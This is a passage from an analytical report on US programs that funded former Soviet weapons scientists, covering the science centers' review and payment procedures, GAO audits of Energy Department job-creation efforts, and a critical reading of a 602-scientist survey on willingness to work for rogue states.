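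The host government also certified which team members had enough weapons expertise to pose a proliferation risk. The centers called these people senior weapons scientists, and a team's chance of getting American money depended heavily on how many it included. The State Department could not independently verify the certificates, so an institute had a reason to apply the label too broadly, and its government had little reason to object. GAO reports no cases of false certification, but its count of 9,700 senior scientists on American-funded projects through 2000 relies on these certificates.

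### Three reviews in Washington

The center forwarded the proposal to the governments on its board. In the United States it went to the State Department, which handled about 1,000 proposals a year and ran three reviews of each.

In the policy review, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked projects for conflicts with American foreign policy. They asked, for instance, whether an institute was in Belarus, where the United States had human rights concerns, or was working with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. They also checked whether another American program was already paying the same people. The review depended on what the officials happened to know about an institute. It gave institute directors a reason to avoid Iranian contracts, or at least visible ones.

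Scientific reviewers considered whether the work was worth doing and who would do it. Advisers from the American nuclear weapons laboratories sent each proposal to two or three specialists, some of whom knew the applicants. They then agreed on a recommendation. Reviewers also considered whether the work might lead to a product, though this was a secondary aim that other programs pursued more directly.

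The scientific review also applied the rule on team makeup. The United States set a minimum share of weapons scientists, although the Moscow center itself did not. In 1996 the U.S. minimum was 60 percent of a project's personnel, counting anyone with weapons-related experience. By 2001 American reviewers recommended rejecting a project if senior weapons scientists made up less than half the team, but the United States would share the cost of some such projects with other donors.

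The rule was meant to keep the program from turning into general aid for Russian science, which had hundreds of thousands of poor researchers and relatively few who knew how to build a warhead. It allowed other people to take part because weapons scientists often needed them. A bomb physicist who moved into medical imaging would do better with a colleague who already knew the field. The rule also allowed technicians, but only as a minority, since the State Department considered them a smaller threat than senior scientists. That judgment looks doubtful if much weapons knowledge is tacit and held by the people who ran the equipment.

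In the third review, reviewers checked whether the project itself could help someone build weapons. A proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once failed this review. State Department officials told GAO that the same technology could launch multiple warheads. The scientists may well have wanted only to sell satellite launches, but funding the rocket would have conflicted with the center's purpose of preventing proliferation.

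Most cases were less clear. Research on defending against a disease can look much like research on spreading it, and GAO singled out biology as needing particular care. Reviewers also considered whether a harmless project would sustain a weapons institute that would otherwise have had to cut back.

The American reviewers allowed some weapons-related physics. In its report for 2005, the ISTC describes an American-funded project at Sarov to build a test stand for studying implosion, the rapid inward collapse of a metal shell. Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, took part in three related experiments. Bomb designers use implosion to compress plutonium, so the subject was close to the scientists' old work. Sarov's physicists probably learned little from the project that would help them make weapons, and it kept them in contact with American colleagues. Reviewers had to weigh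 cases like this individually and could not simply exclude a list of topics.

After the three reviews, officials from the same departments met to settle the American position. Before the Moscow board's meeting in March 2001, they considered 148 proposals, found that 92 met the American criteria, and funded 31 of those. Money was clearly the limit, since two-thirds of the acceptable projects got no American support. Officials favored strong research, teams with many senior scientists, and institutes of particular concern.

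The aims of funding good science and making contact with particular institutes sometimes conflicted. The National Research Council heard that a grant from the center was a "seal of quality" that helped scientists find other funding. But GAO learned that a project with fairly weak science might win support if Washington especially wanted contact with the institute. This made sense for a nonproliferation program, but it made some grants weaker evidence that a scientist could compete for civilian money.

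### Approval and the project agreement

The statute gave scientific advisers 30 days to return their reviews and the executive director 45 days to send the proposal on. The board normally had at least another 45 days to consider it. Even when these deadlines were met, a team could wait three months or more for an answer. The center's own review in 1996 found the deadlines for scientific advice difficult or impossible to meet.

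The board decided by consensus. The Kyiv center's treaty excluded countries eligible for projects from the final vote on funding, since they had already given or withheld their consent. In practice the funding parties agreed among themselves whether one government would cover a whole project or several would split it. By 1998 the average Moscow project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months.

Before an approved project received any money, a member of the center's staff worked with the team on a project agreement, a binding contract with a detailed work plan, a schedule and conditions for payment. Funding parties could ask for changes at this stage. The State Department sometimes required an American partner, extra oversight or more trips to the West.

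The trips were also meant to build ties with foreign colleagues, from whom many of these scientists had been cut off throughout their careers. The program's designers thought that someone with friends and prospects in the West would be less likely to consider an offer from Iran. The ISTC's guidance for participants, *Role of Foreign Collaborators*, calls productive collaboration "an essential element" in funding decisions. But Russian researchers told the National Research Council in the mid-1990s that some Americans who had eagerly backed their proposals then did little, perhaps making one short visit a year. The center would not pay for Western partners to travel, which saved money for the scientists but probably contributed to the problem. Scientists whom GAO interviewed in 2001 reported frequent contact with their partners, so collaboration may have improved by then.

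The agreement also gave the institute the rights to any invention, allowed the funding party to receive an exclusive commercial license in its own territory, and guaranteed the named inventors at least 15 percent of the institute's royalties. These terms partly addressed the complaint of Russian critics that foreigners would use the center to take the country's best ideas cheaply.

### Paying the scientists directly

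Once the agreement was in force, scientists recorded their hours and the institute sent a financial report every quarter. The center checked the report and paid each person's earnings into a personal bank account, not through the institute. Russia did not tax the money as income.

GAO's work on taxes in 2000 shows how much this was worth. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, the US Energy Department's program for developing commercial technologies, had been paying institutes under contract and leaving them to pay their staff. Three major nuclear institutes said that income tax and payroll deductions took 53 to 76 percent of the US money meant for salaries, which would leave scientists $24 to $47 of every $100.

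The estimate comes from only three institutes, and the loss elsewhere may have been smaller. Even so, a funder that wanted to influence a scientist's choices had good reason to pay the scientist directly. When the Energy Department tried direct payment at Vector, a former biological weapons center in Siberia, participants said their take-home pay rose by as much as 40 percent. The Moscow center's tax exemption was not quite complete, because it paid about $270,000 in sales taxes on equipment and services between 1994 and 1999 and had not recovered the money.

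Institutes could claim overhead for electricity, heating and other running costs, but the statute capped it at 10 percent of direct costs, excluding equipment and travel. (GAO describes the cap more simply as 10 percent of a project's total cost.) If a project spent $200,000 on pay and materials and $90,000 on equipment and travel, the institute could claim at most $20,000. The cap kept directors from absorbing the grant, but it also limited how much the program could support an institute's other work.

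Directors could still get around this by moving the rest of a researcher's salary, which they controlled, to colleagues who had no grant. The National Research Council reported that directors might do so to keep pay fairly even. The researcher's total income could then rise by less than the grant.

In 2001, the centers paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Both centers counted 220 days as a full working year. A senior scientist who worked 100 days, which GAO treated as about four and a half months, earned $2,000 to $2,200.

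The center's own accounts show much the same rate. In 2001 the ISTC paid $29.9 million for about 1.32 million days of work, or roughly $22.50 a day. But the average participant, counting technicians and junior staff, worked only 58 days and earned about $1,300 over the year. The payments were a valuable supplement in a country where institutes often paid late, but relatively few participants could live on them alone.

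The centers paid less than $500 for a month of full-time project work, while North Korean and Iranian recruiters had offered between $1,500 and $5,000. The centers' budgets were too small to match those offers for thousands of people. They relied on scientists preferring to stay home if they could afford to, as most of them evidently did.

### Checking the work

The State Department left monitoring of the scientists to the centers' technical specialists and accountants, most of them Russian or Ukrainian. They spent a day at each project at least once, where they interviewed team members in private, compared timesheets with the financial reports, and looked at prototypes or experimental results. Each project's institute also submitted technical reports every quarter. Between visits, the staff heard from most teams about once a week, because scientists came to the center to order equipment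 or arrange travel.

The State Department told GAO that many of the specialists were former Soviet weapons scientists. This could have made them too sympathetic to the people they were checking, but they also knew the institutes and could judge whether the claimed results were plausible. GAO examined 35 projects at nine institutes and found that the centers were following their procedures. This is fairly good evidence about the process, though GAO chose the institutes to cover different kinds of weapons rather than at random.

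As a second check, the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits Pentagon contractors, carried out 84 audits for the State Department in 1999 and 2000. Technical experts joined 44 of the audits and compared the hours scientists claimed with their logbooks and results. Auditors also confirmed that the people doing the work were the ones named in the work plan, which gave some protection against institutes listing famous weapons designers and sending someone else.

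Most of the problems found involved timekeeping. Some scientists copied the planned number of days onto their timesheets, though in many of these cases the technical auditors thought the scientists had probably worked more than they claimed. Others charged for more than the 220 days allowed. The worst violation in Kyiv that officials could name was by a man who billed for time he had spent in the hospital, and he paid the money back. At one Russian institute, however, some scientists on two projects could not show that they had done the work at all, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the matter.

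The agreements gave institutes 20 to 35 days' notice of inspections, which American officials said was enough time to cover up deficiencies. Host governments also worried about the visits. At Arzamas-16, some project equipment stood in classified areas, and Russian staff told the National Research Council that they feared visitors from countries without nuclear weapons might be looking for weapons secrets. Giving inspectors free access to a weapons laboratory would have created another way for weapons knowledge to spread, which limited how far the funding parties could push for openness.

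### The rest of the year

These checks covered only the hours the centers paid for. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000. Nearly half spent 50 days or less on that work, 75 percent spent 100 days or less, and only about 200 people spent 200 days or more.

Some of these scientists may have spent more time on European or Japanese projects, which GAO's count leaves out. Including that time probably wouldn't change the result much, because the ISTC's 2001 average of 58 days per person covers projects from all its funders. The ISTC calculated that the work of 22,704 people that year added up to about 6,000 full-time jobs. The State Department thought, based on what it called anecdotal evidence, that all the funding parties together had reached about half the senior weapons scientists. But scientists counted as "reached" or "engaged" could include people paid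 for only a few days' work.

The agreements also did not restrict what scientists did with the rest of their time. A Russian physicist could spend the morning on a center project and the afternoon on his country's nuclear weapons. Center officials told the National Research Council that they had meant only to offer other work and reduce the risk of proliferation, not to end weapons research inside Russia. That position was reasonable for nuclear work, since Russia already had the bomb, but harder to defend for biological weapons, which a treaty had banned since the 1970s.

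Work for a foreign client was the greater worry, and the centers had no formal way to detect it. Their staff could not monitor scientists outside the project or after it ended. The State Department told GAO that such tracking would be impractical, but that it kept in touch with current and former participants to varying degrees. Some scientists talked about their other research, but auditors could see only the records of a center's own projects, so they could not tell whether someone was drawing a second salary for the same hours.

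## Programs that tried to create permanent civilian jobs

A typical grant from the Moscow center lasted about two and a half years. Afterward, the scientists went back to living on their institute salaries unless their team won another grant. The economic recovery that officials had counted on in 1992 did not come, so the center's funders faced paying for one project after another with no obvious end. The US Energy Department ran two programs that aimed to create lasting jobs. One looked for products that companies would pay weapons scientists to develop, and the other tried to bring employers to the closed nuclear cities.

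### A laboratory, an institute and a company

Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention began in 1994 as the Industrial Partnering Program and was renamed in 1996. Many of its early projects had no company behind them, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). Instead, an Energy Department national laboratory worked directly with a former Soviet institute to identify promising technologies. The department funded 447 of these projects, largely to make contact with the scientists quickly. It later supported only projects with an American company as a partner, and there were 479 of these by October 2007. Only three projects reached a further category, for businesses that were supposed to support themselves.

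A project with a company partner went through several steps:

1. A scientist at an American laboratory usually wrote the proposal. It listed the foreign participants and classed each as having direct weapons experience, experience with the underlying technology, or neither. Under the department's rules, at least 60 percent of them needed relevant experience from before 1991.
2. The laboratory found an American company. The company had to join a consortium, the United States Industry Coalition, which checked that the proposal included the outline of a business plan.
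3. A board of laboratory representatives reviewed the proposal, followed by the Energy Department and other agencies, including State and Defense.
4. The company signed a research agreement with the laboratory. It was expected to match the government's contribution, either in cash or with staff time and equipment.
5. The institute did the work and sent the results to the laboratory. The scientists' pay came through the Moscow center, the Kyiv center or the Civilian Research and Development Foundation, an American nonprofit organization. The foundation paid only after the laboratory had approved the results. The two centers paid once they had documents showing that the institute had sent them, so it was usually too late to stop a payment if the laboratory found a problem.

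The department hoped the work would lead to a product and that the company would keep employing the scientists after the government money stopped. The matching contribution was a weak test of whether the company was serious, since lending a few engineers costs less than paying cash.

Some partnerships led to business. DuPont worked with Ukrainian and Russian institutes on crop protection products, and Pratt & Whitney worked with the Paton welding institute in Kyiv on repairing turbine parts. But events at a single company could stall a project. In one case, a larger firm bought the American partner and lost interest, and the project sat idle for three or four years and finished eight years after it began. In another, the partner went bankrupt and it took two years to find a replacement. Such delays are common in product development, but these projects existed because the scientists needed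 income.

### The 1999 audit

By mid-1999 the program involved more than 6,100 scientists, according to Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999), and the Clinton administration wanted $30 million for it in the next fiscal year. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) had already reported that the department spent $63.5 million on the program between fiscal year 1994 and June 1998. It spent $39.8 million of this, or 63 percent, in the United States, mostly at the national laboratories that ran and supervised the projects. The institutes received the other $23.7 million.

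GAO could not say how much of that $23.7 million reached the scientists, because the institutes first took out overhead, taxes and other charges.

The audit found that the program had employed weapons scientists on research projects but had not turned those projects into long-term jobs. Program officials did not always know how many scientists they were paying or whether these were the important ones. Some recipients were still working on Russian weapons. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a short notice about the audit, says that some had also assisted other countries' weapons programs, but GAO's own summary mentions only work on Russian weapons.

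Senator Jesse Helms called it "absolutely unacceptable" to give taxpayers' money to people who were designing weapons for the Russian government, the Acronym Institute reported. The program's defenders replied that the audit was more favorable than the headlines suggested. The Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union* pointed out that GAO had credited the national laboratories with "great strides" in opening up the institutes and had judged the overall effort in the national interest. Some of the $39.8 million had therefore bought access to places few foreigners had seen, but this access did not in itself give the scientists civilian jobs, and using the laboratories was an expensive way to get it.

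Congress responded by capping the laboratories' share of the program's funds at 35 percent, starting in fiscal year 2000. It also barred payments to anyone who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction, or who was still working on chemical or biological weapons or missiles to deliver them. The ban did not mention people still working on nuclear weapons. Another rule excluded any scientist or institute that the energy secretary found to have discussed such weapons with a country of concern. The department stopped funding basic research and, in November 1999, hired a tax-exempt American organization to pay the scientists directly.

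### The Nuclear Cities Initiative

The United States and Russia signed the Nuclear Cities Initiative agreement in September 1998. About 760,000 people lived in Russia's ten closed nuclear cities, and about 122,000 of them worked in the main nuclear enterprises. Russian officials thought the cities would need 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years as the weapons complex shrank. The International Reporting Project described residents who depended on backyard gardens because the shops were often bare.

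The initiative was meant to bring in employers, so in Russia it paid for business training, small loans, computers, buildings and some contract research. American staff could work only in the ordinary municipal districts, outside the secret institutes. The Energy Department hoped that businesses there would grow and that Russia would then move the fences inward, shrinking the weapons complex as well as employing its staff. But investors would have to put money into remote cities that foreigners needed permission to enter, in a country that had just been through a financial crisis. GAO warned in 1999 that the initiative might cost $600 million over five years and become a long-running subsidy. It advised the department to stay in three pilot cities, Sarov, Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70) and Zheleznogorsk, until the initiative could show results.

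Two years later, the initiative had created few jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) found that it had spent $15.9 million by December 2000, and that 70 percent of this had again stayed in the United States. Overhead and labor made up three-quarters of what the national laboratories spent there. A Russian deputy minister, who had expected Russia to receive about 65 percent of the money, asked the auditors where it had gone. He said the cities needed about 1,500 new jobs a year. The initiative's 26 projects employed about 370 people, mostly part-time and mostly on research that the American laboratories were paying for.

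About 40 percent of this work was at the Open Computing Center in Sarov. A Western manufacturer had sold 16 high-speed computers to Russia in violation of American export law, and they had ended up at the Sarov weapons institute. Russia agreed to move them to the new center if the United States helped pay for the center. The center's director said that his part-time staff still worked on weapons at the institute and drew salaries there. Officials at the center said that some of the initiative's money also supplemented the scientists' salaries.

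The computing center did produce the initiative's clearest example of scientists moving into commercial work. An American software company needed help modeling fluid flow in engines and turbines. The initiative allocated $40,000 for a trial with four Russian scientists, the company brought them to the United States for training, and by March 2001 they had a commercial contract. A larger plan was to make kidney dialysis supplies at Avangard, a weapons assembly plant in Sarov. The Western company involved expected to employ about 150 of the plant's workers full-time, and perhaps 1,000 eventually, but as of early 2001 it had not yet installed its equipment.

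About half of the 26 projects would not have created jobs for weapons scientists even if they had succeeded. They paid for things like medical equipment and school exchanges, which the department said would make the cities more attractive to investors. None of the industry officials who spoke to GAO said such improvements would make them more likely to invest. Meanwhile, Italy was promoting a European version of the initiative, at an estimated cost of $50 million over five years. Older scientists would develop environmental and energy technologies for companies in Europe, and the program would not try to start businesses in the cities.

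Congress told the department to spend no more than 49 percent of the initiative's 2001 money in the United States. The agreement with Russia later expired, the two governments did not renew it, and the initiative ended in September 2006.

### Small grants and biological institutes

The US government set up the Civilian Research and Development Foundation in 1995 to promote scientific collaboration with the former Soviet states. The foundation gave little direct support to weapons laboratories. Between October 1996 and December 2000 it made 19 grants in Sarov and Snezhinsk, worth about $275,000 in all, or roughly $14,500 each.

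Several American departments, including Agriculture, Defense, State, and Health and Human Services, ran programs for biological institutes. Biological institutes also joined Energy Department projects, some of which led to products. The Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, which took part in three of the projects, was selling a veterinary drug by 2007 and had just begun to market a treatment for parasites in honeybees. In 2000 the Energy Department set up a center, with a $1.5 million grant, to coordinate nine institutes searching for useful biological compounds.

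Other projects failed for ordinary scientific reasons. Government Executive's *Building a Better Cockroach Toxin* (1999) reports that nearly $300,000 was spent on an insecticide from former biological warfare institutes. The Russians believed their protein would kill cockroaches inside computers and submarines without leaving a harmful dust, but American researchers could not reproduce it.

It was also hard to tell which biologists had worked on weapons. An American laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms was paying people from the Soviet biological weapons program. In July 2007 the project's Russian leader told GAO's auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons, and the Energy Department canceled the project that month. His denial may have been false, since the Soviet program had violated a treaty and its veterans had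 reason to keep quiet, but the department had no better information.

### The 2007 audit

The Energy Department said that by April 2007 Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 long-term private jobs. The program had spent about $309 million since 1994. Even if all the jobs were real, that is about $110,000 per job, although the money also paid for years of part-time research.

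GAO tested these claims on 207 of the program's 929 projects. It picked them by judgment, favoring active and expensive projects and including all 50 that the department credited with commercial success. When it checked who had been paid, it had to leave out 42 projects that had made no payments, 14 that were inactive, and 54 that were too old or lacked reliable records, which left 97 projects with 6,453 participants.

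More than half of these participants, 3,472 people, had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals. In another count, 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors interviewed said the program helped them hire and keep younger scientists.

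The program required at least 60 percent of each team to have relevant experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Representatives of several national laboratories thought the minimum was 50 or 55 percent, and one had not heard of any minimum. Proposals went through at least eight stages of review, but teams could change afterward. One project's proposal listed 27 people, and the program eventually paid 152.

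The figures on experience come from what participants declared on their payment forms, so some people may not have disclosed their weapons backgrounds. Russia would not hand over scientists' résumés, and three American laboratory officials said that Russian law made it illegal to ask about the scientists' backgrounds. The sample also leaves out most of the 1990s, because the department did not collect lists of participants before 2000. The audit is therefore better evidence about the program's later years than about the period when the scientists were poorest.

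The jobs were harder to verify because the department relied on an annual survey of companies and institutes and did not check the answers. One company official had calculated the number of jobs he reported by dividing the firm's spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by an average engineer's salary. When the auditors asked about individual projects, several of the reported job totals fell.

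| Project | Jobs reported | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Radioisotopes, Institute for Nuclear Research | 350 | No more than 160 people at the institute, most of them part-time |
| Two projects with one American company | 250 | At one of the two institutes, production had not started and nobody had a new job |
| Thorium reactor fuel, Kurchatov Institute and others | 510 | A separate Energy Department contract had supported more than 400 of the jobs; at most 12 people remained |

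Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time, and their holders could keep working at a weapons institute.

The program was also slow to pay. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes reported waiting three months to a year for their money. In every fiscal year after 1998, the department carried over more unspent money than Congress gave it for the following year. During part of this time, the State Department turned down acceptable science center projects because it could not afford them.

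By 2007 many people involved doubted that Russia still needed the program. Its economy had grown by about 6 percent a year since 1998, and officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said that salaries were arriving regularly and that scientists were unlikely to move to countries of concern. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that it judged no longer needed redirection money. The Energy Department had no criteria for graduating institutes and was funding 35 projects at 17 that the State Department had already graduated.

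### The Energy Department's reply

In a letter GAO printed in the report's appendix, the Energy Department rejected several of the main findings. It said financial records for all its projects, not just the 97, showed that most participants had weapons experience and received most of the money. It argued that younger scientists were sometimes needed to make a project succeed and so attract the older ones. It saw nothing wrong with counting part-time jobs, because what mattered was that a former weapons scientist had civilian work. It also said it had since confirmed the disputed figure of 350 jobs, and that the auditors had declined the institute's offer of further documents.

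GAO replied that the 97 projects it reviewed covered more than 38 percent of the people the program claimed to have reached, and it doubted that the department had had time to analyze all its payment records before responding. GAO said it had declined the documents because the institute was not the source of the 350 figure and could not substantiate the total. The department had not shared its own confirmation.

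The department was right, as GAO acknowledged, that a sample chosen by judgment cannot give a reliable percentage for the whole program. Most of the people the program paid over its full history may well have been real weapons scientists. But the department did not give the auditors evidence to settle either dispute, and its defense of part-time jobs weakens the claim that the program permanently moved people out of weapons work.

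The department conceded more in its later actions than it had in the letter. According to GAO's follow-up notes, it reviewed the program in 2008, canceled two projects at an institute of possible concern, and planned to phase out more than 50 lower-priority projects by 2010. Its intelligence office began checking the lists of participants. In its budget request for fiscal year 2010, the department dropped the targets for jobs created and scientists engaged. By September 2011 it described commercial success as a secondary benefit, and its only remaining performance measure was the amount of money from sources other than the US government.

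### Iraq and Libya

The Energy Department extended the program to Iraq and Libya after 2003, at the State Department's request. It estimated that about 200 Libyan scientists had dangerous knowledge. But the Libyan government had said it would keep paying them, so the usual reason for a grant did not apply. American specialists instead helped convert former weapons facilities. At Tajura, once the home of Libya's nuclear research center, they helped scientists move into desalination and water chemistry.

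Through May 2007 the department had spent about $934,000 on five projects in Libya, and $910,000 of that, or 97 percent, went to its own national laboratories. GAO objected that this ignored the 35 percent limit on laboratory spending. The department answered that the limit applied to the whole program, and that Congress had set it to get money to former Soviet scientists who, unlike the Libyans, needed pay. That was a reasonable account of the limit's purpose, but it also meant that the work in Libya was mostly technical advice and did little to redirect scientists by paying them. The department never adopted GAO's recommendation.

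In Iraq, where the work began in 2004, the department had spent about $2.7 million and approved 29 projects by May 2007. They included studies of radon exposure, radioactive contamination in Baghdad's watershed, and wheat that could tolerate salty soil. The projects were short because the country was so dangerous, and officials at Sandia, the laboratory that managed most of them, acknowledged that few had commercial potential. They could give some Iraqi scientists temporary civilian work but little prospect of permanent jobs. By the American military's account, Abu Malik, the chemical weapons engineer from Muthanna, joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005, a year after the department started looking for Iraqi scientists to employ. He had the kind of background the department was looking for, though one recruit is thin evidence against the program.

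## Did grants make scientists less willing to work for a rogue state?

Nobody could count the sales of weapons knowledge that redirection programs prevented, and the funders could not reliably count any that took place. In the late 1990s a Pentagon adviser said that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. According to Issues in Science and Technology, no one knew how many had moved to countries that might want biological weapons. In November 2001 GAO told a Senate subcommittee that the science centers and both Energy Department programs had difficulty showing conclusively that they kept weapons knowledge from spreading.

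To judge a grant, a funder needs to know its additionality, the difference between what the recipient does with the grant and what they would have done without it. Suppose three weapons scientists each receive a grant. The first would never have worked for Iran. The second takes the money and still advises an Iranian client in the evenings. The third turns down an Iranian offer because the grant is enough to live on. The program's records would show all three doing peaceful work, but the grant stopped only the third from selling expertise to Iran. Nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the grant, so researchers have to compare recipients with similar people who did not get one, which hardly anyone tried to do for the first ten years.

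### What the programs counted instead

The National Research Council committee that went to Russia in the mid-1990s found that the Moscow center had clearly met its primary objective of offering weapons scientists civilian work. By March 1996 about 12,500 scientists and engineers had received some pay from it. The committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists, who were earning enough to get by where they were. It reasoned that this made them less likely to leave, except perhaps for Europe or the United States.

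The reasoning is sensible, but the committee had little evidence to test it against. All 13 institutes took part in the center's work, so there was no group without grants for comparison, and the committee could not interview the scientists who had already left. Researchers at Obolensk acknowledged that many of their best colleagues had left, but they did not know or would not say where they had gone. Nothing the committee heard suggested that these people had gone to rogue states, though a visiting delegation could not expect to learn much more than that.

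The center's grants reached many people at Arzamas-16 but may have prevented little emigration. The center had given the largest number of its grants to the two laboratories that designed Russia's warheads, and about 1,200 people at Arzamas-16 were receiving them. But the committee judged that recruiters were less likely to lure scientists from there than from other places, because the city was remote and the government tightly controlled where the staff could go. The center still had reason to fund them, because a warhead designer could do more damage than most scientists and the committee sensed that discontent in the city was growing.

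The White House budget office's *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* (2004) rated the State Department's redirection work "Moderately Effective." The work, which by then included several smaller programs as well as the science centers, received full marks for purpose and planning, 80 percent for management and 60 percent for results.

The department's yearly measures were again mostly counts. It reported that 460 institutes were taking part in American-funded projects in 2004, up from 363 in 2002, and that there had been 24 graduations, against a target of 18. Graduation gives some indication of an institute's finances, but a solvent institute can still employ someone who sells advice abroad.

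Half of the 60 points for results came from one question, whether independent evaluations showed that the program was effective. The budget office answered yes, citing GAO's audits, the Moscow center's reviews of its own management, and a university-affiliated study of how well the center helped institutes support themselves. As the budget office described them, these studies dealt with management and money, so they could not show how many scientists would otherwise have sold their knowledge. The office also wrote that ten years of auditing had found no irregularities. That cannot be right, because GAO had already reported that some scientists on two projects could not show they had done the work.

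The budget office wrote that the department needed to do more to show that scientists stayed in peaceful work, and recommended looking into regular attitude surveys and long-term tracking. The department later reported that an outside survey of Ukrainian scientists was beginning. For long-term tracking, it listed a conference to plan the next year's audits, but the audits checked work on current projects and could not track scientists who had moved on.

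### The survey of 602 scientists

The State Department had by then paid for one study that came closer to measuring additionality. Deborah Yarsike Ball, a national security analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed Russian scientists in 2002 and 2003. They wrote in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a PONARS Eurasia policy memo, that they did the survey because the West had spent heavily to keep weapons scientists at home but they had seen no evidence that the programs were effective. Ball gave the main results in a December 2004 lecture, which the Wilson Center summarized in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Twelve years after the agreement to create the Moscow center, she said that, to her knowledge, this was the first systematic comparison of participants in the American programs with nonparticipants.

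Researchers asked 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes across Russia whether they would consider taking a job in their own profession for one year in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Half of the scientists had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied for one without success, and 38 percent had never applied.

About a fifth of the scientists said they would be willing to work for a rogue state. The share was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among those who had not, whether or not they had applied for one. Recipients of Western grants were also less willing than scientists who had received only Russian grants. Older scientists, women, and people living in or near Moscow were less willing than others.

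The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Rates of 12 and 25 percent in two equal groups average 18.5 percent, but the overall share given in the lecture was 21 percent. Missing answers or weighting might explain the gap. It is too small to change the main comparison, but the percentages should be treated as approximate.

Ball said bluntly in her lecture that "the programs work." In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, she and Gerber (2005) also judged them a success overall, but warned that policymakers still had to deal with the fifth of scientists who would consider going to a rogue state.

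If the grants caused the whole difference between the groups, then of every 100 recipients, 25 would have considered a job in one of the four countries without a grant and 12 still would with one, so the grants would have changed 13 answers. The other 87 people would have answered the same way in either case, assuming that no grant made anyone more willing to go. Even on this generous reading of the survey, most of the money went to people whose answer it did not change. It could still have been well spent, since the funders could not have known in advance which 13 people to pay.

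### Other explanations for the difference

The difference is probably too large to be due to sampling chance. Treating the 602 scientists as a simple random sample gives a range of about 7 to 19 percentage points for the true difference. The real uncertainty is greater because the scientists came from only 20 institutes, and colleagues tend to be alike.

A more serious problem is that the grants did not go to scientists at random. Reviewers chose strong proposals, often from scientists who had foreign partners. These scientists had better prospects in Russia and the West, so they had less reason to consider working for Iran. Scientists who disliked the West, or who could not write a proposal in the form Western reviewers expected, were less likely to apply. The 12 percent might therefore reflect the kind of scientist who wins a Western grant, and those scientists might have given the same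 answers without the money.

The comparison with Russian grants helps a little. Scientists with Russian grants had also persuaded someone to fund them, so ability alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but they may still have had weaker ties to the West. Scientists who had applied unsuccessfully for Western grants would have been a better comparison group, because they had shown the same interest in Western money. They made up only 12 percent of the sample, about 72 people, and the 25 percent figure combines them with everyone who never applied. Statistical adjustment for age, sex and city can remove some of the differences between groups, but not differences in outlook or connections that nobody measured.

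The survey gives little support to the idea that the way grantees were chosen also hid part of the grants' effect. The science centers were supposed to favor people with dangerous skills, and if those people had been more willing to go abroad than others, the grants would look less effective than they were. But scientists who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than those who had not.

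Respondents with weapons experience were as willing as their colleagues to consider working in the four countries, although some people had hoped that patriotism or a long habit of secrecy would keep weapons scientists from working for a hostile state. This was despite the fact that most respondents expressed a strong sense of moral responsibility for how others used their research, and a majority approved of restricting weapons researchers' right to work abroad. If need and opportunity influenced both groups in much the same way, the funding parties had reason to worry about weapons scientists, but no more reason to expect disloyalty from them than from other researchers.

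The result may not hold for the scientists who worried governments most. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, including both warhead laboratories. Nuclear specialists had been the largest group on the Moscow center's early projects, so the survey missed many of the program's main beneficiaries. Nuclear designers in closed cities lived under tighter controls than chemists at ordinary institutes and had fewer civilian uses for their skills. These differences could make them more or less willing to work for a rogue state. Many of the respondents are also better described as scientists in fields that could be relevant to weapons, though Ball and Gerber call them weapons scientists.

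The survey also measured the effect of Western grants in general, which could have come from private foundations as well as the science centers. Half the sample had received one. If the grants did make people less willing to work for a rogue state, it is unclear whether the science centers' elaborate system of certificates, reviews and audits achieved more than a simpler research grant would have.

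The survey's funder and Ball's employer both had a stake in the programs. The State Department ran the American side of the science centers, and Ball worked for one of the weapons laboratories, which as a group had advised on the centers' projects and received much of the Energy Department's redirection money. Ball ended her lecture by calling for adequate funding for the programs. The numbers are still usable, because the authors reported an awkward result, that a fifth of the scientists would consider working for a rogue state, and published it in *International Security*, a leading peer-reviewed journal. But these ties are a reason to rely more on the percentages than on the claim that the programs work.

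### What people say and what they do

A scientist who tells an interviewer that he would consider a year in Syria is answering a hypothetical question, without having to weigh a contract or persuade his family. If a fifth of the 60,000 Russian specialists counted by Schweitzer had been ready to leave, recruiters would have had 12,000 people to choose from. The known cases and attempts, including the 64 engineers from Miass, come to well under 1 percent of that 60,000. Some sales of expertise certainly remain secret, but the difference is so large that most of the willing scientists must either never have received a suitable offer or not have acted on one.

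A grant that halved the number of scientists willing to consider working for a rogue state might not have halved the number who did. The effect on behavior could have been larger if the grants mainly influenced people who were close to leaving, or close to zero if the few who sold their knowledge were unusually greedy, resentful or committed to a cause. A survey of 602 people provides very little evidence about a type of person as rare as one in a thousand.

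People may also have concealed their views, and grant recipients had more reason to do so. A scientist living partly on Western money might well have hesitated to tell researchers from an American laboratory that he would work for Iran. If even a few recipients hid their willingness for that reason, the grants would appear more effective than they were. The question also covered only taking a job abroad, not answering a foreign client's questions from home.

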